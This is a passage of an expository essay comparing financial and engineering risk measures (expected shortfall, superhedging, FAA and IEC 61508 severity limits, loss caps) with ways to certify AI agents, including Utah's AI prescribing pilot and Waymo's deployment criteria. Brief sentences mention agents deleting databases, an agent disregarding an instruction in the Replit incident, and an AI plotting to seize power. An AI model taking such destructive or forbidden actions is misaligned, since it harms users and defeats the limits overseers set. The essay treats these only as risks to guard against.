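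Insurers in the European Union still use value at risk, at 99.5 percent over one year, under Solvency II. Switzerland's solvency test for insurers uses expected shortfall at 99 percent, also over one year. The argument for the Swiss choice is that policyholders bear the losses once an insurer has run out of capital, so the size of those losses matters to them. The usual defence of the European choice is that few insurers have enough data on losses worse than one year in 200 to estimate their average.

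The first column of figures in the next table gives each measure for normally distributed losses, in standard deviations. The second gives each measure for losses with a fatter tail (Student's *t* distribution with three degrees of freedom), in that distribution's own units, so only figures in the same column are comparable.

| Rule | Measure | Normal losses | Fat-tailed losses |
|---|---|---|---|
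| Basel, earlier | Value at risk, 99% | 2.33 | 4.54 |
| Basel, new | Expected shortfall, 97.5% | 2.34 | 5.04 |
| Solvency II | Value at risk, 99.5% | 2.58 | 5.84 |
| Swiss test | Expected shortfall, 99% | 2.67 | 7.00 |

For normal losses, Basel's change makes almost no difference. For fat-tailed losses, expected shortfall requires 11 percent more capital than value at risk at the Basel levels, and 20 percent more at the Swiss level than value at risk does at the European level. These differences are modest because both distributions are smooth, so a loss just beyond the value at risk is only slightly larger than one just below it. System B's losses jump from $100 to $1,000,000 with nothing in between, so the choice of measure matters far more for such an AI agent than for a typical bank.

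The Basel reform, known as the Fundamental Review of the Trading Book (FRTB), has also been slow to take effect. Banks calculate expected shortfall only if they use their own models, and they can instead choose a standardised approach with formulas set by regulators. Bank of Montreal and UBS already operate under the new rules, and both chose the standardised approach (Wood, 2026, *Already under FRTB, some banks hope for modelling reprieve*). The United States proposed its version without a deadline (Bautzer and Wilkes, 2026, *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal*). In Europe, temporary relief granted in June 2026 did little to encourage banks to use their own models (Bautzer, 2026, *Permanent FRTB reforms seen as vital for IMA adoption*), and the European Commission was still settling its final changes in December (Wilkes, 2026, *EC likely to ditch standardised rebate in final FRTB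 reforms*). Risk managers expect even the softer rules to bring only a small increase in banks' use of their own models (Wilkes, 2026, *FRTB revamp won’t restore models to past glory, risk managers say*). If a regulator required AI developers to model their own worst cases, many of them might also look for a simpler option.

People's preferences between the two measures also depend on whether they have to pay for the worst losses. Sarykalin and colleagues observe that a trader who won't have to cover large, rare losses may like value at risk because it permits them, while the company's owner, who does have to cover them, would probably choose expected shortfall. An AI developer whose contract limits its liability is in a position like the trader's, while its customers, or the people its system affects, are in a position like the owner's.

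### Limiting the tail in AI systems

Researchers have begun to apply expected shortfall to AI models, some by adding a safeguard to a finished model and others by changing how the model learns.

Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*, use a threshold much like the one in Scale AI's READY procedure, but choose it to limit expected shortfall instead of to meet a target pass rate. For each prompt, a language model writes several responses and a second program scores how toxic each one is. The system may use only responses that score below the threshold, and declines to answer if there are none. People also rate the responses to a sample of prompts. For each possible threshold, the method takes the worst human rating among the permitted responses to each prompt, and estimates the expected shortfall of those ratings with a margin for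 sampling error. It then picks the loosest threshold that stays within the limit. If the sample is large enough, the true expected shortfall is within the limit with 95 percent confidence, even if the scoring program often disagrees with people.

Chen and colleagues tested this with Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, on 10,000 prompts from a collection designed to test for toxic text. They used 60 percent of the prompts to set the threshold and measured the results on the rest. Expected shortfall stayed within every limit they tried. The method takes extra computing because the system keeps generating responses until one scores below the threshold. It needed more attempts when the limit was stricter and when the scoring program disagreed more with the human ratings.

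The test was far easier than certifying an agent at the 99.5 percent level. Its highest level was 90 percent, so the limits applied to the worst tenth of prompts rather than the worst 1 in 200. Toxicity scores also have a maximum, which dollar losses often lack. The "human" ratings came from another AI model. The guarantee no longer holds if users start sending different kinds of prompts.

*Conformal Risk Training* (Yeh, Christianson and colleagues, 2025) builds the limit on expected shortfall into training. In one experiment, a model predicts electricity prices for the next 24 hours, and the operator of a large battery uses the predictions to decide when to buy and sell. A single setting between 0 and 1 scales all the trades down. The simplest way to limit the expected shortfall of the operator's losses is to train the model as usual and then turn the setting down far enough, but this also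 shrinks the profits. Yeh and colleagues instead recalculate the setting at each step of training, so the model learns to make predictions that need less scaling down. Both approaches stayed within the limit at the 90, 95 and 99 percent levels, and the second improved the operator's average result (profit less deductions for strain on the battery and lost flexibility) by 7.2 to 22.6 percent. Training for the best average result and adding the limit afterwards brought no improvement.

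The guarantee requires a known maximum for the loss, because the method adds one imaginary case with the maximum loss to the data. For the battery, Yeh and colleagues chose a maximum of 100 after seeing that no loss in their training and validation data exceeded it. An unprecedented price spike could cause a larger loss, and a limit on the tail is meant to protect against such events. A higher maximum also increases the number of cases needed. If a single failure could cost $1,000,000, certifying an expected shortfall of $1,000 at the 99.5 percent level would take about 200,000 cases, even if none of them produced any loss.

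Safe RLHF is a variant of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model to write responses that people prefer. It scores helpfulness and harm separately and limits the average harm score. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) instead compares the whole distribution of harm scores with that of a reference model. The ideal is *stochastic dominance*, which means that the new model is no more likely than the reference to exceed any given level of harm, so its exceedance curve is never higher. The method can also weight the comparison towards the worst responses, which makes it a comparison of expected shortfall, or towards a single quantile, which corresponds to value at risk.

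They trained a model with 3 billion parameters in each of these ways. The table shows how many responses the harm-scoring model classed as safe, and how an independent AI judge compared each version with Safe RLHF on HarmBench, a separate set of harmful requests.

| Training method | Safe responses | HarmBench: less harmful / tie / more harmful than Safe RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF (limits the average) | 93% | n/a |
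| Dominance, all levels weighted equally | 92% | 38% / 22% / 40% |
| Dominance, weighted to one quantile | 88% | 40% / 29% / 32% |
| Dominance, weighted to the worst cases | 97% | 29% / 47% / 25% |

Before this training, 55 percent of responses were safe. Weighting the worst cases produced the most safe responses in the table and cut unsafe ones to 3 percent, compared with 7 percent for Safe RLHF. The version that targeted a single quantile did worse than Safe RLHF on average, although its results varied by about 10 percentage points between training runs. These results fit the theory, but the same model scored harm in both training and testing. On HarmBench, which had an independent judge, both versions did slightly better than Safe RLHF, but by less than the variation between runs.

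The version that weighted the worst cases had a higher average harm score than Safe RLHF, and the scoring model rated its responses less helpful. The method also doesn't enforce strict dominance, because its constraint adds up the improvements over the reference and doesn't count any level at which the new model is worse. With equal weights, a model could satisfy the constraint through large gains on mild cases while its worst responses deteriorated. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee depends on no such deterioration occurring, and say that the deterioration typically shrinks towards zero as training proceeds.

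### Rare extremes and the scale of harm

An average over the worst cases can still hide a much rarer disaster. Suppose a third system, C, also fails on 5 tasks in 1,000. Nearly all its failures cost $100, but one task in ten million causes a loss of $1 billion. Its expected shortfall at the 99.5 percent level is $20,100, almost the same as B's. Over a million tasks a year, B loses about $100 million almost every year. C loses about $500,000 in most years, but at least $1 billion in about one year in ten. A company with $200 million in reserve could cover B's losses in a typical year but couldn't cover a $1 billion loss from C. Even at the 99.99 percent level, both systems have an expected shortfall of about $1 million, and C's is clearly larger only at higher levels.

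For some kinds of loss the average doesn't exist. Suppose that above some size, the probability of a loss greater than *x* is proportional to 1 ÷ *x*^*a*. If *a* is greater than 1, then at high levels

expected shortfall = value at risk × *a* ÷ (*a* − 1).

With *a* = 3, the expected shortfall is 1.5 times the value at risk. With *a* = 2 it is twice as large, and with *a* = 1.1 it is 11 times as large. If *a* is 1 or less, it is infinite, and no system with such losses could meet any limit. Real losses have some ceiling, at most the total wealth available to lose, but with a tail this heavy the expected shortfall depends mostly on where the analyst sets that ceiling. The average of a test sample is always finite, so it wouldn't reveal that the expected shortfall is infinite.

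Expected shortfall also requires a scale that measures how many times worse one outcome is than another, because it is an average. A pass rate requires only a line between success and failure, and value at risk requires only a ranking of outcomes by severity. The harm scores in RLHF come from a model trained on people's judgments of which of two responses is more harmful. Chen and colleagues point out that scores learned this way capture the order of responses but not the distances between them. A response with a harm score of 20 isn't necessarily twice as bad as one with a score of 10, so an average of these scores has no clear meaning outside the training process.

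Measuring losses in dollars avoids this problem as long as all the harm is financial. Suppose one agent destroys $1,000,000 worth of data once in 10,000 tasks, and another injures someone once in 100,000 tasks. At the 99.5 percent level, the first agent's expected shortfall is $20,000. The second's is $10,000 if the buyer values an injury at $5 million, and $40,000 if the buyer values it at $20 million. A buyer with a limit of $25,000 would accept the second agent at the lower value and reject it at the higher one.

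## Superhedging: allowing no shortfall at all

A buyer who can't decide on a dollar value for an injury might instead require that the system never injure anyone. The equivalent in finance is superhedging, which covers the obligation in every outcome the model allows. A superhedger needs to know which outcomes are possible, but not how likely they are.

### The price of covering every outcome

In a complete market, only one set of pricing probabilities fits the prices of traded assets. In an incomplete market many sets fit, and each can give the obligation a different price. The cheapest superhedge costs as much as the highest of these prices, according to a theorem that Föllmer and Leukert build on:

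*U*₀ = sup E\*[*H*].

Here E\* is the average under one set of pricing probabilities, and "sup" is the least upper bound of these averages over all the sets that allow no riskless profit.

Suppose a share costs $100 today and will end at $50, $100 or $150, with an interest rate of zero. The seller of a call with a strike of $100 will owe $50 if the share ends at $150 and nothing otherwise. The average final price under the pricing probabilities must equal $100, so the highest and lowest outcomes must have the same probability *q*, between 0 and 0.5. The call's price is 50*q*, which is between $0 and $25, and the superhedge costs $25. The seller puts up $25, borrows another $25 and buys half a share. After repaying the loan, the seller has $50 if the share ends at $150, exactly enough to pay the buyer, and nothing if it ends at $50. If the share ends at $100, the seller owes the buyer nothing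 and keeps $25.

A superhedge often leaves a surplus like this because it covers outcomes that don't happen. Föllmer and Leukert describe how the seller can withdraw the excess as the share's movements rule out the worst cases. The seller still needs all the capital at the start.

### From near-certainty to certainty

*Neural network approximation for superhedging prices* (Biagini, Gonon and Reitsam, 2021) proves that, in markets where people trade at separate points in time, the cost of a quantile hedge converges to the cost of a superhedge as the required probability of success approaches 1. The cost also converges in the earlier Black-Scholes example, where a 99.5 percent hedge costs 83 percent of the full price. By the same formulas, a 99.9 percent hedge costs 93 percent of it and a 99.99 percent hedge costs 98 percent.

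The theorem doesn't determine how fast the cost rises, and nearly all of the increase can come when the required probability of success is already close to 100 percent. Suppose a seller has sold a one-year call with a strike of 1 on a share that costs 1. Just after the sale, the share's volatility settles at 30 percent with 99.6 percent probability, and otherwise at some higher level with no upper limit. A hedge designed for 30 percent volatility costs 0.119 and succeeds at least 99.6 percent of the time. A hedge that works at every possible volatility costs 1, more than eight times as much.

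Föllmer and Leukert study a similar model, in which the volatility jumps to an unknown level on a known date. If that level has no upper limit, a seller who superhedges buys the share and holds it until the jump. The seller can then calculate the cost of a perfect hedge at the new volatility, keep that amount and withdraw the rest.

### When the cheapest superhedge is the share itself

One share is always enough to superhedge a call, because the call never pays more than the share is worth. Whether the seller can do it for less depends on how far the share price can move. If a $100 share can end at zero, at $100 or at some maximum price, superhedging a call with a strike of $100 costs

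$100 × (maximum − $100) ÷ maximum.

The cost is $50 with a maximum of $200, $90 with a maximum of $1,000, and $99 with a maximum of $10,000. As the maximum grows, the cost approaches $100, the price of the share.

In stochastic-volatility models, where volatility itself changes at random, the cost depends on whether volatility has an upper limit, as Cvitanić, Pham and Touzi (1999) show in *Super-replication in stochastic volatility models under portfolio constraints*. Without a limit, the share could rise or fall by any amount in the time that remains, so the cheapest way for the seller of a call to rule out a shortfall is to buy the share at the start and hold it. Neufeld (2017) extends this result to a wider class of models in *Buy-and-Hold Property for Fully Incomplete Markets when Super-replicating Markovian Claims*. If volatility has a limit, the cost is the Black-Scholes price at the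 highest permitted volatility, according to *Measuring and hedging financial risks in dynamical world*. The table applies this to a one-year call whose strike equals the share's starting price.

| Highest possible volatility | Cost of the superhedge, as a share of the stock price |
|---|---|
| 30% | 12% |
| 60% | 24% |
| 100% | 38% |
| 200% | 68% |
| No limit | 100% |

The strategy in the last row requires no theory, because the seller just buys a share and holds it. But it is unaffordable, because no customer would pay $100 for the right to buy a $100 share when the share itself costs the same. *Super-replication in Fully Incomplete Markets* (2015) proves that in fully incomplete markets, a seller who knows the exact probabilities can't superhedge for less than one who knows nothing about them. *Approximate hedging problem with transaction costs in stochastic volatility markets* (2015) points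 out that trading costs can make superhedging this expensive even when volatility is constant.

Limiting the possible outcomes can lower the cost of superhedging, and so can adding a new instrument. Neufeld gives the example of a put option, which is the right to sell the share at a fixed price, called the strike. A share plus a put, minus a loan equal to the strike, pays exactly what the call does. If the put costs 12 percent of the share price and the strike equals the share price, the cost of superhedging the call falls from 100 percent of the share price to 12 percent.

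### Formal guarantees for AI

The closest counterpart in AI is a mathematical proof that a system will stay safe. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out a family of methods with three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. A *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* checks the system against the specification and produces a proof or another quantitative guarantee.

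Dalrymple and colleagues argue that tests alone can't provide enough assurance for critical systems, because testers may miss serious failures and conditions in use may differ from test conditions. They compare AI today with bridge building in the 1870s, when about a quarter of new bridges collapsed within the decade. Better theory later helped reduce the rate to less than 0.4 percent per decade.

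The guarantee can be a proof that the system meets its specification for every input, which resembles a superhedge. It can also be a proven upper limit on the probability of a violation, which is a chance constraint that rests on a proof instead of a test. Whether this second kind of guarantee limits severity depends on what the specification counts as a violation.

Every such guarantee holds only relative to the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would provide. A trained simulator that nobody can inspect ranks low, a causal model that human experts have fully audited ranks higher, and a model with a proven link to the laws of physics ranks higher still. At the highest level, the verifier uses no world model and the specification must hold in every possible world. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that engineers could apply that much rigour to social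 phenomena.

People are especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing a set of things a person might do, without probabilities, and requiring the system to be safe whichever of them the person does. A superhedger treats share prices the same way, and the drawback is similar. The more behaviour the set includes, the fewer useful actions the verifier can approve. If a user might do anything at all with a chatbot's answers, the chatbot can be guaranteed never to contribute to harm only if it doesn't answer.

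One objection is that the world may be too complex to model accurately. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a model can include its own uncertainty, and that every approach to safety relies on assumptions, which a world model at least makes explicit. They also argue that if an AI can reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans, accurate models must be possible. This argument applies better to an AI that plots to seize power than to an assistant that deletes a database by mistake, because the mistake doesn't require an accurate model of anything.

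Including the model's uncertainty also turns certainty back into a probability. In an example from Dalrymple and colleagues, the model is wrong with a probability of at most *ε* at each step. A system that provably meets its specification in the model then meets it in reality for *n* steps with a probability of at least

(1 − *ε*)^*n*.

If *ε* is 1 in 1,000, this comes to only 37 percent over 1,000 steps. To reach 99.5 percent, *ε* would have to be about 1 in 200,000, and somebody would have to justify that figure. The formula also puts no limit on the harm when the model is wrong.

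Researchers are still working on the world models themselves. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists formally verified models as a research direction but says that sound abstractions of physical laws "remain challenging to construct". *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026) reviews 163 works and warns that accurate predictions don't establish safety, because errors in observation, memory or planning can still lead to unsafe decisions. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes agents that learn models a verifier can analyse, and that correct those models when they don't match reality.

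Safeguarded AI, a programme of the British public funder the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), is the best-known attempt to put these ideas into practice. It has scaled back its ambitions for controlling AI and expanded those for its tools. The programme originally hoped to build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind a verified "gatekeeper", but by May 2026 timely international agreement on this looked less likely, according to Ammann in *Safeguarded AI*. ARIA had also cancelled an £18 million strand of work on specialised AI models and put the money into tools for modelling and proof. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general-purpose models were improving so fast that they would probably soon have the necessary skills anyway.

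The programme's first focus is cybersecurity, where formal proof has already had success. Ammann cites an earlier American project in which formally verified software, including the core of an operating system, withstood sustained attacks by testers, even on a manned helicopter. Proving that software follows its specification requires a much smaller world model than proving that nobody gets hurt. Ammann expects AI to do more of the proving, leaving people to check the specifications and assumptions. The programme also plans monitors that compare what happens in use with the model's predictions. These could reveal that a model is wrong, though perhaps only after harm has begun.

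### Forbidding irreversible actions and approving every action

A company can also rule out the worst failures by blocking an agent from taking irreversible actions. It might let the agent archive a record but not delete it, or draft a payment but not send it. If the software enforces the rule, the agent can't take any action on the forbidden list. This approach assumes that the list is complete, which is easy to get wrong. An agent that can't delete a record may still be able to overwrite it with blanks. A company can correct a wrong price on its website, but it can't easily recover the goods it sold at that price before then.

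A strict version of the rule has the same problem as superhedging by buying the share. An agent barred from all irreversible actions could do very little, because nobody can unsend an email or make a customer forget bad advice. Backups work more like Neufeld's put option. Once a company can restore a database within minutes, deleting it becomes reversible, and the company can let the agent do more at little extra risk.

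Human approval of every action guarantees that nothing takes effect without a person's consent, but it prevents harm only if reviewers have the information they need and judge it correctly. Suppose a review costs $20 and reviewers catch 90 percent of failures. Reviewing a million tasks then costs $20 million, which is 40 times the total cost of system A's failures ($500,000). Review is worthwhile for system B because it prevents about $90 million of losses, though about ten of B's million-dollar failures still get through.

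### Caps on loss

A cap on loss is less ambitious than any of these guarantees. It lets the system fail but limits how much one failure can cost. If the pass rate is at least *r* and no failure can cost more than *M*, then

average loss per task ≤ (1 − *r*) × *M*, and expected shortfall ≤ *M*.

The second limit holds at every level, because an average can't exceed the largest loss in it. With a pass rate of 99.5 percent and a cap of $1,000, the average loss is at most $5 per task. A pass rate works best as a release criterion when there is a cap like this, because limiting both how often the system fails and how bad a failure can be limits the average harm.

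Systems A and B show how much difference a cap makes. If B's buyer capped the cost of any failure at $1,000, the pass rates would stay the same.

| | A | B without a cap | B with a $1,000 cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass rate | 99.5% | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| Total loss in a million tasks | $500,000 | $100.5 million | $590,000 |
| Expected shortfall at 99.5% | $100 | $20,098 | $118 |

A buyer who knew only the pass rates would now be nearly right to treat the two systems as equals. Under the formula, lowering the cap from $1,000 to $100 reduces the limit on average loss as much as raising the pass rate from 99.5 to 99.95 percent. If the developer is struggling to remove the last few failures, lowering the cap may be much easier.

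Spending limits and restricted permissions are the simplest caps. A bank can refuse any purchase above $500 on an agent's payment card. A database can let the agent change only one customer's record at a time, so that one mistaken command can't erase a million records. These limits don't depend on predicting the agent's behaviour. They are also far easier to verify than the agent, since it can be proved that a payment program never sends more than $500 without analysing the AI. The Singapore Consensus notes that guarantees can cover just some parts of a system and still leave people with less to control.

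### Acne prescriptions in Utah

Utah's newest medical trial combines a cap of this kind with human review. In October 2026, the state authorised Nolla Health to let an AI issue first prescriptions for acne (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). The state's two other new AI health trials cover prescription refills and pelvic floor therapy (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*).

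The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. The list excludes isotretinoin, an oral acne drug that can cause severe birth defects, so the AI can't prescribe that drug however badly it misjudges a case. The restriction would still work if the AI's pass rate were much lower than expected.

Physician review loosens in three stages. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients before it takes effect. For the next 400 patients, physicians review the AI's decisions afterwards, and from then on they check a weekly sample. So at most 400 patients receive a prescription without prior approval before the final stage begins.

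The consumer group Public Citizen (2026) had objected to this kind of design in May, in a letter about Utah's AI prescribing trials. It warned that human review becomes "episodic rather than continuous". A hypothetical fault shows why this matters. Suppose that in the last stage the AI writes 500 prescriptions a week, physicians check 20 of them, and a new fault spoils 1 prescription in 50. The chance that four weekly samples all miss the fault is

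0.98⁸⁰ ≈ 0.20,

even if physicians recognise it whenever they see it. About 40 patients would have received a faulty prescription by then. With a list of mild treatments, most of them might suffer nothing worse than irritated skin. With a list that included dangerous drugs, the same review schedule would be much harder to defend.

The list limits the harm from the treatments, but not the harm from a wrong diagnosis. If the AI mistakes another disease for acne, the cream may be harmless while the disease goes untreated. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) forbids Nolla to disclaim or limit its legal liability for physical or medical harm from the AI's outputs, including harm from a wrong diagnosis. Nolla therefore has a financial reason to care how severe its failures are, unlike a developer whose contract limits its liability.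 The agreement also restricts the trial to the services in Nolla's proposal, so the company can't add stronger drugs unless the state signs an amendment.

### When a cap holds

The formula applies only if something outside the agent enforces the cap and the agent cannot change it. An instruction to the agent is not enough, as the Replit incident showed.

Even an enforced limit may fail occasionally. Suppose the $1,000 cap works in 99 percent of failures, and in the other 1 percent the loss is $1,000,000. With a 99.5 percent pass rate, the limit on average loss is then

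0.005 × (0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000) ≈ $55 per task,

which is 11 times the original $5. The expected shortfall can now reach $10,990. To keep the million-dollar losses from outweighing all the others in this calculation, the cap would have to work in about 999 of every 1,000 failures.

A cap on each failure also doesn't limit the total loss. An agent with a $500 limit per purchase could get stuck in a loop buying the same $400 item every minute and spend $24,000 in an hour. Or it might split a forbidden $2,000 order into four permitted ones. A daily budget of $2,000 would stop the loop after five purchases. But if the company runs 1,000 copies of the agent, a shared fault could make them all spend their budgets on the same day, for a total of $2 million. The company therefore needs one budget for all the copies, set at a sum it can afford to lose.

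Halting the system after a set number of failures can also limit the total loss, but how well this works depends on how quickly the failures are noticed. For example, a business might give system A 1,000 tasks a day and halt it after 50 failures. If someone notices each failure at once, a shared fault costs $5,000. If the business learns of the failures only when customers complain the next day, all 1,000 tasks will have failed, at a loss of $100,000.

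Finally, *M* covers only the kinds of harm that the cap restricts. An agent with a $500 spending limit can still send a customer list to the wrong person or give someone dangerous medical advice without spending anything. Even when the agent does spend money, the amount can be a small part of the damage. If a hospital's purchasing agent orders the wrong $200 part for a ventilator, the bank will approve the payment, and the harm to a patient who needs that ventilator could be far greater than $500.

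## Separate limits for each level of severity

A spending limit can't protect the ventilator patient, but the hospital can limit how often it will accept an injury and set a looser limit for wasted money. Safety engineers similarly sort failures into classes by severity and allow a lower probability for each more severe class.

### Five classes of failure in aviation

The best-known limits of this kind come from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and apply to large passenger airplanes. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) describes how manufacturers can assess each *failure condition*, meaning the effect of one or more failures or errors on the airplane or on people.

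| Class | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | No limit |
| Minor | Some discomfort, slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins, possible injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the airplane | 1 in 1 billion |

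The probabilities go back to the Concorde programme and are only orders of magnitude. In the two worst classes, a manufacturer can still comply if its figure is up to three times the limit. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), the rule behind the guidance, standardises the criteria across an airplane's systems, including flight controls and engines.

Besides meeting the numerical limit on probability, a design must not allow any single failure to cause a catastrophic failure condition. Engineers have to assume that any one part can fail on any flight, however reliable it is. A part that fails once in 100 billion hours would easily meet the numerical limit, but the FAA would normally still reject a design in which that part alone could bring down the airplane. The FAA makes an exception for failures that any experienced engineer would agree cannot happen, but manufacturers may not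 use a probability calculation to argue for that exception.

Under the FAA's rule, several failures count as one unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent. This would matter a great deal for AI systems that check each other. Suppose an agent issues a destructive command in 1 task out of 10,000, and a separate checking program fails in 1 task out of 1,000. If the two failures are independent, a destructive command gets through about once in 10 million tasks. If both programs run on the same model and make the same mistakes, it could happen once in 10,000. The company would have to treat the two as a single failure until it could show otherwise.

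Each limit applies to one failure condition, not to the whole airplane. An airplane with 100 catastrophic failure conditions, each exactly at the limit, would have a total probability of catastrophic failure of about 1 in 10 million per flight hour. For each failure condition, the manufacturer has to add up the probabilities of all the causes, so it can't meet the limit by listing each cause separately.

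Meeting a numerical limit isn't enough for the FAA, which won't accept a calculated probability of 1 in a billion if experience indicates that the failure can occur. For some evacuation equipment, it requires particular design features or reliability demonstrations instead, because it concluded that evacuations vary too much for anyone to calculate a meaningful probability. A regulator of AI agents could likewise require restorable backups, for example, rather than an estimate of how often an agent will delete a database.

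### Integrity levels in industry

IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems in factories and other plants, limits how often a safeguard may fail. Each safeguard, such as an automatic shutdown valve, receives one of four safety integrity levels (SILs), depending on how much it has to reduce the risk. The limit applies to the probability of failing when needed if the safeguard acts only in an emergency, and to the rate of dangerous failures per hour if it works continuously.

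| Level | Highest probability of failure when needed | Highest rate of dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100,000 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 million |

Suppose a dangerous build-up of pressure occurs once in 10 years, and the plant's owner will accept an explosion once in 50,000 years. The valve may then fail at most once in 5,000 emergencies, which requires SIL 3. The $1,000 cap on system B's losses in the previous section had to work in about 999 of every 1,000 failures, so it would also need SIL 3.

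Engineers can also choose the level with a risk graph, a chart that Engineers Ireland's *Safety integrity levels* reproduces. Its outcomes range from no safety requirement to a single electronic system not being enough. According to HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, the highest reliability anyone may claim for a system in continuous use is one dangerous failure per billion hours.

The second edition of the standard dates from 2010, and the third is expected in early 2027, according to the 61508 Association's *Standards Development*. Genorma's *IEC 61508-1 ED3* lists new requirements in the draft for staff competence and for the independence of safety assessors.

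### Several chance constraints at once

A limit for each class of severity amounts to several chance constraints at once. A buyer who adopted this approach for an AI agent could require, for each of several amounts *m*,

Prob{ loss > *m* } ≤ *ε*ₘ,

with a smaller *ε*ₘ for each larger amount. A pass rate is the constraint for *m* = 0, and each further constraint puts a ceiling on the exceedance curve at another point.

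These ceilings also limit the average loss, because the average loss is the area under the exceedance curve. The curve never rises as losses get larger, so it must stay below a staircase that steps down at each amount. The area of a step is its width in dollars times its height in probability. The table shows this calculation for hypothetical limits, assuming no loss can exceed $100 million.

| Loss | Highest probability per task | Width of the step | Most it can add to the average loss |
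|---|---|---|---|
| More than $0 | 1 in 200 | $100 | $0.50 |
| More than $100 | 1 in 10,000 | $9,900 | $0.99 |
| More than $10,000 | 1 in 1 million | $990,000 | $0.99 |
| More than $1 million | 1 in 100 million | $99 million | $0.99 |

A system that meets all four limits loses at most $3.47 per task on average. Its expected shortfall at the 99.5 percent level can't exceed 200 times that, or $694.

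System A meets every limit. System B loses $1 million in 1 of every 10,000 tasks, so it exceeds the third limit by a factor of 100. System C loses $1 billion in 1 of every 10 million tasks, so it meets the first three limits but exceeds the fourth by a factor of 10. Expected shortfall at the 99.5 percent level was almost the same for B and C, but with separate limits the buyer can see which size of loss each system causes too often.

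The bound of $3.47 depends on the $100 million maximum. If the top class has no upper end, its step is infinitely wide, so the bound is infinite. A system that caused a $1 trillion loss once in 100 million tasks would meet all four probability limits, but its average loss would be at least $10,000 per task. The buyer needs a separate reason to believe that losses have a maximum, such as an enforced cap.

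Severity has a natural maximum in aviation, because the number of people on board limits most of the deaths an airplane can cause. Industrial standards can lack such a maximum. For example, criteria suggested by Britain's gas engineering institution, IGEM, allow a commercial loss of more than £500 million once in 10 million years. A loss of £500 million at that rate averages £50 a year, but a loss of £500 billion would fall in the same class and average £50,000 a year.

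For deaths, IGEM uses a sliding scale instead of classes. The highest tolerable frequency of an accident that kills *N* people is

0.01 ÷ *N* per year,

so an accident with 10 deaths may happen once in 1,000 years and one with 100 deaths once in 10,000 years. Even this scale needs a maximum. If it applies to accidents with *N* or more deaths, the average is at most 0.052 deaths a year when no accident can kill more than 100 people, and 0.098 when the maximum is 10,000. With no maximum the bound is infinite, although it grows so slowly that even a rough maximum is useful.

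Each class still has the same weakness as a pass rate, since losses of $11,000 and $1 million count equally towards the third limit in the table. More classes reduce this problem. With a limit at every possible loss, the requirement becomes the stochastic dominance that Chittepu and colleagues aimed for when they trained a language model, but somebody has to justify every one of those limits.

### Waymo's twelve criteria

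Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, is the clearest case of a company using severity classes to decide whether an AI system may go into service. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025), written by Waymo employees, describes the twelve criteria the company applies to each new version of its driving system. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* says the company also reviews readiness before it releases safety-relevant software updates, expands into new areas, or introduces new vehicle models.

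| Criterion | What Waymo examines |
|---|---|
| System safety | Hazards from faulty parts, design gaps and foreseeable misuse |
| Cybersecurity | How feasible an attack is and how much harm it could do |
| Verification and validation | Whether the system passes the tests for each requirement |
| Collision avoidance testing | Responses to other road users' dangerous moves, compared with a reference driver |
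| Predicted collision risk | Collisions per million miles at each level of severity, compared with human drivers |
| Impeded progress | Improper stops, slow driving and stranded vehicles |
| Rules of the road | Compliance with traffic law |
| Vulnerable road users | Behaviour near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
| High-severity assessment | Performance in situations that could cause serious injury |
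| Conservative severity estimates | Software bugs, rated by their worst plausible consequence |
| Risk management | Remaining risks above "very low", with deadlines for resolving them |
| Field safety | Problems that appear in service, including whether to suspend it |

Waymo's predicted collision rate comes closest to setting a separate limit for each level of severity. Waymo estimates the rate from real collisions, near misses and simulations of what could have happened, then compares it at each level of severity with a human benchmark adjusted for driving conditions. A single overall rate could hide a higher rate of serious injury. Suppose human drivers have 4 collisions per million miles, including 0.02 that cause serious injury, while a driverless car has 2, including 0.04 that cause serious injury. The car has half as many collisions overall but twice as many that cause serious injury.

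Serious collisions are too rare to assess by their rates alone, so in its high-severity assessment Waymo also lists the foreseeable situations that could cause serious injury, checks how many of them its tests cover, and measures how the car performs in each. It also tracks how often new ones turn up. If engineers keep finding them, the list is probably far from complete. Waymo prioritizes improvements partly by how common each situation is, so a very rare one could still go unaddressed for a long time.

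Favarò and colleagues say that nobody can yet combine all the risks of such a system into one figure, and that no single criterion can establish safety. Senior managers therefore weigh the twelve results together. A steering committee makes a recommendation and a safety board decides. The board can also limit how many miles the fleet may drive, where it may drive them, and how quickly the new version reaches all the cars. Limiting the miles reduces the expected number of serious collisions even if the rate per mile is worse than predicted.

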